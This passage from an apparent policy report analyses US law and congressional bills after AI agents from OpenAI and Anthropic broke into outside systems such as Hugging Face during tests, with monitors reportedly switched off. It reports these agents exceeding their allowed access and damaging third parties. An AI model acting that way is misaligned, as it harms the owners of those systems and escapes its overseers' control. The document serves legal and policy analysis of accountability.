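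The first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the CFAA concerned an agent that had its user's permission but not the website's. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The browser on the user's computer handles all communication with Amazon, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

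In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there, as Mondaq reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the order on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The judges also relied on the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, since Amazon's theory could have turned ordinary shoppers into criminals.

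Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)), so Perplexity's users can keep shopping through the assistant while the case continues in the trial court. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims. Amazon may still enforce its terms of service against users, and the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law, which lets people sue over harm.

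The ruling gives OpenAI limited protection. Its July tests had no outside user, and the agents ran on OpenAI's own systems. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI is therefore the most likely to count as the person using it. Ropes & Gray warns AI companies that a court may rule differently if an agent communicates directly with a third party's servers instead of going through a user's device. OpenAI would therefore have trouble arguing that its agents, and not the company, accessed Hugging Face's servers, but it could still deny that it meant them to.

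For consumer products, the ruling may leave nobody guilty. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to find out what a competitor charges, and the agent breaks into the competitor's database, the shopkeeper accessed the database but never intended a break-in, and the developer, on the court's reasoning, may not have accessed anything. In a comment on McCarthy's (2026) account in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that a software provider could become the legally responsible party if it does enough to help its users, but that the court did not explain how much is enough.

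### Investigations and lawsuits so far

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It explicitly covers people who use agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

An executive order cannot create a crime or reduce what prosecutors must prove. This instruction covers only access that is already illegal, and its wording fits a criminal who uses an agent to break into computers much better than a developer whose test went wrong. Cohen and colleagues still advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and why, because the record could help rebut a charge of recklessness.

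Nobody had filed criminal charges over the incidents by 13 October, but the California Attorney General had opened an inquiry after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face and an Australian government health website (Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). Some lawyers told the Associated Press that any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden because there was no evidence that the developers had designed their models to hack other networks (Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Techdirt quotes a more cynical suggestion from TechCrunch that the Justice Department might be keener to bring charges if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company.

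Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. It might have had a reasonable contract claim, because OpenAI was a customer and a company can break a contract without meaning to. Whether OpenAI did so would depend on the terms it had accepted and whether they covered its agents' conduct. A negligence claim would be harder, because courts in many states restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial.

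### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) so that a lack of human intent no longer protects the companies behind an agent from liability. Accounts differ on whether they have introduced the bill. Graham reported on 1 October that they had, but Hawley's press release of the same day, carried by Targeted News Service, only "announced" it, and LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described plans to introduce it.

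According to 葉's summary, the bill would make operators criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. The word is odd here because recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind, not software's, but the summary is a Chinese paraphrase of an English bill and may not match its wording. Roll Call reported that Hawley had earlier spoken of making users liable for reckless deployment, which suggests that the operator is the one who must be reckless.

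The difference could decide a case. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to track competitors' prices, and the vendor warns that the agent occasionally tries stolen passwords. The retailer leaves it running unattended, and it breaks into a competitor's database. A jury could easily find that the retailer had ignored a known risk, but it would be much harder to prove that the retailer knew the break-in would happen.

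A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. Frontier developers would almost always meet the knowledge condition, because they measure their models' hacking ability before release, so a trial would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would have a weak case on that question, because it left monitors off and its staff had already seen warnings.

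Liability is less clear in Anthropic's three incidents. Anthropic could argue that it reasonably relied on its contractor, Irregular, to keep the test environment closed, while a prosecutor would ask why nobody at Anthropic had checked the connection. Irregular might itself count as an operator because it ran the environment, depending on the bill's definition.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is an unusual basis for a crime. 葉 reports that Murphy warned of possible prison for executives whose products cause harm. Prison seems fair for an executive who knew that a model was breaking into other companies and let the tests continue, but harsh for an engineer who overlooked a badly configured network. Congress could keep the negligence standard for compensation and fines but require at least recklessness for a conviction. For the bill's civil provisions to work, Congress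 would also have to address the CFAA's existing ban on suits over negligently designed software.

The bill would let both the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers, including for attempts and conspiracies. Many federal laws let states bring civil suits, but federal prosecutors normally handle federal crimes, so states would probably be limited to civil suits. Those suits could still matter a great deal if the Justice Department is reluctant to bring a case against a leading American company.

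Bailey doubts that amending the law would help, partly because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. The objection has some merit, because under the bill as 葉 describes it, a company could be guilty over a careless AI agent when the developer of an equally careless ordinary program would not be. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes a separate offence of failing to prevent harm, which avoids having to fit an AI system's conduct into the definition of a crime. The model is British law, under which a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors would have to prove the harm and its connection to the company's systems, and the company would then answer for its own failure to prevent it.

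### The AI LEAD Act

"At the end of the day, they're a product," Hawley said of AI agents at the September hearing. S. 2937, which he and Durbin introduced a year earlier, applies that idea to AI systems of every size. It would create no crimes. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), a developer would have to pay for harm that it caused in any of these ways:

- It designed the system without reasonable care.
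- It failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not match an express promise that the developer had made.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was sold or distributed.

The last of these is strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it "exercised all possible care". A victim who claims careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A court could also infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, which would help victims who cannot inspect the model.

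Deployers, the bill's name for those who use or operate an AI system, would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could keep stronger protections.

Suppose a medical supplier's ordering agent breaks into a clinic's records and corrupts them, and a patient gets the wrong drug. The patient could sue the agent's developer, and the court would normally dismiss the supplier from the case if the developer could pay. It's less clear that the clinic could sue. The bill refers to harm to a "business or consumer" in its headings and defines a claimant as any "person", which includes companies. But the clause that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

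Hugging Face would have the same problem as the clinic. It would also struggle to establish strict liability, which depends on a defect at the time of "sale or distribution", because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage. A careless-design claim also depends on the design at that time, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. Congress would have to add internal tests to the bill for it to cover them. The bill would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier. The criminal part of the Hawley–Murphy bill could not cover earlier conduct, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

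| | CFAA today | AI Agent Accountability Act, as 葉 describes it | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault of the operator | Intentional unauthorised access | Knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage | Substantial modification or intentional misuse, with some exceptions |
| Fault of the developer | Intentional unauthorised access | No reasonable safeguards, and it knew or should have known of the hacking ability | Careless design, poor warnings or a broken promise; none for a defective product |
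| Consequences | Prison, fines, compensation | Criminal and civil liability | Compensation, civil penalties, court orders |
| OpenAI's position on the July facts | Probably not liable | Probably liable as a developer | Probably not liable to Hugging Face |

According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Trahan has proposed another liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties here are those who aren't the developer's customers, so the bill could be more useful to a company in Hugging Face's position.

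### Strict liability or existing law

LaCasse reports that Ohm wants Congress to make developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. He would also give people a right under the CFAA to sue over an agent's attack. A victim would then have to prove what the agent did, but not that the company had been careless. This matters because the developer holds most of the evidence of carelessness. OpenAI chose what METR could see, and an injured patient would start with much less information than METR had.

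Strict liability also gives a company a reason to skip a dangerous activity that no precaution can make safe. Suppose a test is worth $200,000 to a developer but has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million disaster, even with every reasonable safeguard. The expected harm is $500,000. A developer liable only for negligence would run the test because it would owe nothing if the disaster happened, while a strictly liable developer would cancel it because the expected damages exceed the test's value.

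Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock its cage, though he hesitated to call the models tigers. The comparison supports Ohm more than Nelson's wording suggests, because in most American states a tiger's owner has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. Someone who thinks AI agents are more like ordinary machines will prefer to make liability depend on whether the company was careful.

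Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, takes that view. He told the House Oversight Committee on 2 December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people built the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He argued that the law can already require them to act with reasonable care, and that the Federal Trade Commission could do more (CyberScoop). At the same hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to find out where existing laws are inadequate before writing new ones. He warned that writing a regulation could take two or three years, by which time the technology would look entirely different.

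Chilson's account fits what OpenAI has admitted about its monitors. Ohm agrees with him that the FTC and state courts have a role. Ohm praised the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new problems. But judges can develop it only if someone sues, and Hugging Face has not sued. The FTC can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue, although it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

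Burlison's argument that the CFAA could already apply is weaker, since that law requires intent. His warning about speed is also more persuasive against detailed technical rules than against a liability law, because what counts as reasonable care can change with the technology without a new act of Congress. Chilson's position is close to the developer's duty in the Hawley–Murphy bill, which also depends on reasonable safeguards. The main difference is that the bill would write that duty into federal law and attach criminal penalties to it.

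Opponents of new liability also argue that it would slow American companies down. The libertarian magazine Reason claims in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that S. 2937 and Hawley's testing bill would set back American AI and the economy. A large developer can insure against lawsuits and spread the cost over its customers, so the burden would be heaviest on small firms. Ohm's proposal would limit that burden by confining strict liability to serious injury and death, so it would not have applied to any of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

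Open-weight developers have a better reason to worry, because they cannot control a model once someone has downloaded it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models, 葉 reports. They said these models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect. Making developers liable for every later misuse could have much the same effect as the bans the letter opposed.

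Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the publisher of an open-weight model could argue that careful testing and built-in refusals were all the precautions it could reasonably be expected to take. A victim would reply that a safeguard is not reasonable if the publisher knows strangers can remove it in an afternoon. S. 2937 would protect a developer from strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification, so a publisher might still have to pay if its original design contributed to the harm.

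S. 2937 could also discourage American companies from using foreign open-weight models. If an American firm builds an agent on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and a court cannot reach the Chinese developer, the firm could be liable as if it had developed the model itself. The firm could try to recover any damages it paid from Moonshot, but a court would already have found Moonshot out of reach.

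## Why has Congress not passed any of these bills?

By early December 2026, no committee appears to have voted on any of the main bills, including the liability bills, and neither chamber had passed one. The best-documented reason is that Republicans controlled both chambers and their leaders mostly did not want new rules for AI companies. Members who did want a law disagreed about whether it should override state AI laws, and the House had a six-week recess before the November election. There is less evidence that lobbying or rivalry between committees stopped any particular bill.

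### How far the bills got

A bill normally leaves committee through a markup, a meeting where members amend it and vote on it. The Senate hearing of 30 September and the House hearing of 2 December were about the AI break-ins in general, so neither moved a particular bill closer to a vote.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | In committee since September 2025 |
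| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Durbin, Hawley | In committee since September 2025 |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Gillibrand | In committee since June |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Moran | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee since June |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu, Moran | In committee since July |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan | In committee since July; revised summary in November |
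| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Warner | In the Senate Commerce Committee since July |
| Antitrust exemption (S. 5105, H.R. 9914) | Schiff and Banks; Latta and Whitesides | In the Judiciary committees since July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | Introduced in September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Announced on 1 October; accounts differ on whether the sponsors have introduced it |
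| AI Safety Board bill | Warner, Schatz | Cruz blocked a request to pass it on 29 September |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune | Talks at a standstill in late September |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Outline published in November |

Most bills never leave committee, so the lack of progress on the bills from the summer of 2026 is not unusual. The two bills from 2025 are more revealing because they had been pending for almost ten months when OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and they still did not get a vote.

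In September, two senators tried to skip the committees by asking for unanimous consent, a procedure under which the Senate passes a bill at once if nobody objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to do this on 16 September for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that he thought his idea was the only one with a chance in the near term. He called a broader AI bill "impossible" before the election and probably after it. Nothing suggests that his bill passed.

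On 29 September, Warner tried to pass a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set binding technical standards. Developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for imminent threats to national security. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to stop the bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

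Cruz objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and warned against legislating "hastily". He had a point about haste, since the bill had not yet been numbered or marked up, although he chairs the committee that could have marked it up. His objection alone does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

### The White House and the voluntary commitment

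President Trump has openly opposed AI regulation. In mid-September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). On 29 September he promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026).

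Later that day the White House released the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the technology executives had signed. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists steps for doing so. It also concedes that Congress or regulators might one day have good reason to make those steps binding. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for record stock market listings would put safety ahead of their share price.

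Republican leaders could cite the commitment instead of passing a bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, stood outside the White House and praised its "robust internal controls" without promising any legislation. But the commitment can't be the original reason for the delay, because Johnson had taken the same position two weeks earlier, on 15 September, when he said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

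Johnson's view mattered more than the commitment because the Speaker largely decides what the House votes on. Trump's opposition worked mainly through leaders who agreed with him or did not want to oppose him. None of the statements quoted here included a threat to veto a particular bill, and Congress never sent him such a bill.

### Competition with China

Johnson mainly argued that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive, Roll Call reported. Cruz also describes AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

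This is a serious argument against a moratorium, but none of the main bills would impose one. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and the argument applies much better to that ban than to a requirement to report incidents within seven days. It has some force against Warner's 45-day access rule if a Chinese competitor could use the time to catch up. A liability law could slow companies down by making them more careful, though mostly in the kind of work that led to the July break-in.

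The administration has been willing to help Chinese companies in other ways. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Even so, anyone who thinks the race with China rules out a reporting duty should worry at least as much about selling China the chips.

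### Disagreements among Republicans

Some Republicans support regulation. Hawley wants mandatory testing before release. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's word "hoax", but wanted the industry to draft its own rules first and Congress to then turn some of them into law. Senator Ashley Moody of Florida asked witnesses at the September hearing about options for incident reporting. House Republicans are lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act.

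Republicans who wanted a law had no single proposal to press on their leaders because they disagreed about who should control shutdowns and testing. Kennedy would leave companies in control of the off switch, while Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Hawley would put the Energy Department in charge of testing, and Obernolte would rely on private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department.

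John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, told reporters on 15 September that he did not see an AI measure ready for a vote. Republican senators held a policy lunch that day, and several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, divides lawmakers who might otherwise have passed a bill together. It has already caused one big fight in Congress, over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025.

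Obernolte and Trahan proposed a milder version in June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office explained which laws would be affected (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

| State law | What it covers | Effect of the June draft |
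|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Developers must publish summaries of their training data | Overridden |
| California SB 942 | Watermarks in AI-generated content, among other things | Partly overridden |
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Safety duties for the most advanced models | "Federalized" |
| State laws on the use or deployment of AI | For example, rules for a hospital that uses an agent | Not affected |

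"Federalized" means that federal standards would replace the states' safety rules, although state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In both cases a state could no longer apply its own rule, so saying "federalized" instead of "preempted" mainly makes the proposal sound gentler.

The line between development and deployment is clear in simple cases. A state could still require a doctor to approve an agent's prescriptions, because that rule is about use, but it could not require the agent's developer to publish its training data. A rule about how a developer tests its agents would probably count as regulating development, so the draft would have stopped states from responding to the Hugging Face break-in with their own testing rules.

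The FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced in July, has a narrower clause aimed at state rules on catastrophic risk. In September, Roll Call still described the bill as overriding state laws on AI development for three years. California's law on training data would be more likely to survive the narrower clause, since a summary of training data has little to do with catastrophes, but the frontier safety laws would still be at risk.

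Cruz is the most prominent Senate supporter of preemption, which the Trump administration also favours. He told the Senate that federal standards must deal with a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". His complaint has some basis, since California and New York set different deadlines for reporting an incident.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the June draft's override of state laws a "generational mistake" and argued that it would turn the minimum protection states now provide into a maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

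The preemption clause lost the sponsors some natural allies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the draft because of the clause. Removing it might win such groups back, but would give Cruz and the White House less reason to accept new federal duties. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, did not treat the clause as disqualifying, since he cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

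A three-year limit makes the override easier to accept, but the June draft would also have ended the authority of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, after three years. Unless Congress acted, the states would then regain their powers and the main federal body for testing models would lose its authority. The shared deadline could push Congress to renew the system, or it could leave nobody ready to run it.

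California has meanwhile continued to pass AI laws. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent verification organisations for new frontier models by 1 January 2028. He also signed AB 1405, which requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. If Congress passed a three-year override in mid-2027, it would last until mid-2030, well past both dates. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organisations, so without an override a large developer might need one assessment for California and another for the federal government.

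Steinhauser said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a reasonable test. Under that test, a federal law could override a state's incident-reporting requirement only if it required an equally prompt federal report. The sponsors' bill moved closer to meeting that test between June and July.

### The Senate talks on a duty of care

The bill with the most powerful backers was never introduced. Cruz and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, spent September negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune and Klobuchar had gotten a similar AI bill through committee in the previous Congress. LaCasse reports that people familiar with the talks said a large part of the motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Coxon had quit with a warning that the race to build self-improving models might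 lead to human extinction.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, Rozen (2026) reported the main idea in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

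Under the Senate proposal, the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a release. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary issue an order first, and the developer would generally have to wait for a final order before going to court. The Senate proposal fits well with the wish for "independent judges" that Cruz expressed when he objected to Warner's bill.

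A duty of care spares Congress from having to list every precaution in advance. Under the proposal, the Commerce Department could have asked OpenAI why its monitors were off during a hacking test, even though no statute mentions monitors. But the proposal was about catastrophic risks, so OpenAI could have replied that its test did not threaten a catastrophe.

Stan (2026) reported on 14 September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, had made her concerns public on 9 September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go. On 15 September Cantwell called for strong federal standards with independent testing, while Thune wondered whether the bill would get "any traction".

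By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said their committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). "I'm frustrated by that," said Cruz, who blamed the lack of agreement between the parties and put off any markup until the lame-duck session, between the election and the end of the Congress. In October Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. There is no sign that a markup followed in November.

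The negotiators did not publish a text or explain which clauses they could not settle, so the reason for the breakdown is uncertain. Preemption may have been the obstacle, since Cruz insisted on it and Cantwell distrusted it, but the strength of the duty itself may have been just as hard to agree on.

In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on an existing bill, S. 2938, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The leaders did not schedule a vote, and Blumenthal was still asking colleagues for support at the hearing on 30 September. Even with a vote, the bill would have needed the support of 60 senators to overcome determined opposition.

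### Committees and agencies

The bills give power to different departments, and different committees oversee those departments. H.R. 9917 relies on Homeland Security, S. 2938 on Energy, and H.R. 9477 and the FRONTIER Act on Commerce. Changes to hacking and antitrust law normally go through the Judiciary committees. A bill that combined reporting, testing, shutdown and liability could need several committee chairs in each chamber to cooperate.

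Members disagree about which department should be in charge. Trahan said her bill would keep AI safety out of the national security agencies and give it to Commerce, where the public could follow the work. Cruz thought Warner's bill gave Commerce too much power. Hawley held his hearing in the subcommittee he chairs, which covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

The clearest evidence of a fight over committee jurisdiction comes from after the election. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House lobbied against a special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. This doesn't show that such rivalry stopped the 2026 bills, because leaders who didn't want a vote could decline to schedule one even without a dispute between committees.

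### Lobbying and election money

The largest developers were publicly asking for a law, which makes company lobbying a less likely explanation for why none has passed. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now", and told Roll Call that it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked leading companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted time for safety measures to catch up.

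Other executives, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, playing down the danger of runaway AI and stressing each company's responsibility for its own products. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which it feared could expose trade secrets.

A company can sincerely want a federal law and still use private meetings to weaken the parts that would burden it most. Lehane's statement also promised support for state laws that strengthen AI safety, which doesn't fit neatly with some critics' suspicion that large developers want federal rules mainly to escape state ones. Altman declined to testify at Hawley's hearing, which did little to support OpenAI's claim to openness, although the company said it had received the invitation only five days earlier.

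Companies and their backers on both sides of the argument also spent money on the election. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light, uniform national rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. This money may have made some members cautious, but nobody can compare donations with votes on the bills because none of the bills came to a vote.

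### The calendar and the defence bill

The House was due to leave Washington in mid-September and return after the election on 3 November. A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before it left.

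OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in on 21 July, about eight weeks before the recess, and the House's usual August break took up part of that time. This left very little time to pass a complicated bill. Lack of time explains much less about why S. 2938 and S. 2937 have not passed, because they had been in committee since 2025. Congressional leaders also set the calendar, and Congress can move quickly when they want it to.

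The annual defence bill was another way to pass rules on agents. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. There is no clear evidence that either version kept Gottheimer's standards for agents or any other provision on agents.

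In November, much of the attention moved to a different AI amendment, as members of both parties wanted to use the defence bill to tighten controls on chip exports. Anyone hoping to add agent standards at that stage would have had to compete with that effort for attention.

### What the election changes

Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members take office on 3 January 2027, when every bill in the table above lapses, and Trump remains president for another two years.

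| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The numbers in the table hold only if Democrats vote together, which they did not do on preemption. Finding four Republican senators to support a modest bill seems possible, since Hawley has already sponsored several bills. Finding 11 who would vote to override a Trump veto would be much harder. A Democratic majority might therefore do better by putting AI rules into the next defence bill, because presidents are reluctant to veto those.

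Congress can investigate without the president's signature. At the House Oversight Committee's hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised to scrutinise how companies test models that can hack. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies could not call their models "too strong or unpredictable to control" while leaving gaps in their own systems, CyberScoop reported. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for mandatory tests of dangerous hacking abilities before release. Republicans preferred to rely on existing law. The committee can question executives and demand documents, but other committees would write most of the legislation.

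Democrats have not settled who should lead that work. Senators were debating a select committee on AI in late November, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. As of October, Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee. Such committees can hold hearings and attract attention, but often cannot send a bill to the floor. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so she could decide what happens to a duty-of-care bill she was not invited to negotiate.

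A smaller group in the House is trying to keep the issue bipartisan. Whitesides, Moran and Beyer launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November and cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). A caucus is an informal group with no power over bills. Its members can bring in experts and recruit co-sponsors, but overriding a veto would take more than seven Republicans.

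*The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that company leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Two days after the election, the technology coalition Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

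Democrats also gained six governorships and the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. States may therefore pass more AI laws before Congress passes any. Companies would then have more to gain from federal preemption, and Democrats would find it harder to concede.

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues cite this as evidence that voters appear to have given Congress a mandate on AI, which goes a little too far because the poll combined two subjects. A voter could be angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills without wanting a federal kill switch.

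### Was it right to wait?

The bills provide a good argument for waiting. If Congress had passed the AI Kill Switch Act in August, the law would now have an exclusion for testing that may leave the Hugging Face break-in uncovered. Members also knew much less then, because METR did not publish its findings on the agents' motives until late that month. Congress can be slow to fix a law, as it has been with the 1986 hacking statute.

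Waiting also lets Congress learn from the states. California's reporting rules are already in force, and New York's are about to start. After a year or two, officials should know whether companies send them useful warnings or many trivial ones.

Delay is harmful because the bills would take so long to have an effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the first independent assessment might not arrive until about two years after enactment. By then, the models that worried Congress in 2026 would be long out of date. The incidents have continued, and by December CyberScoop was listing hacks by models from Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

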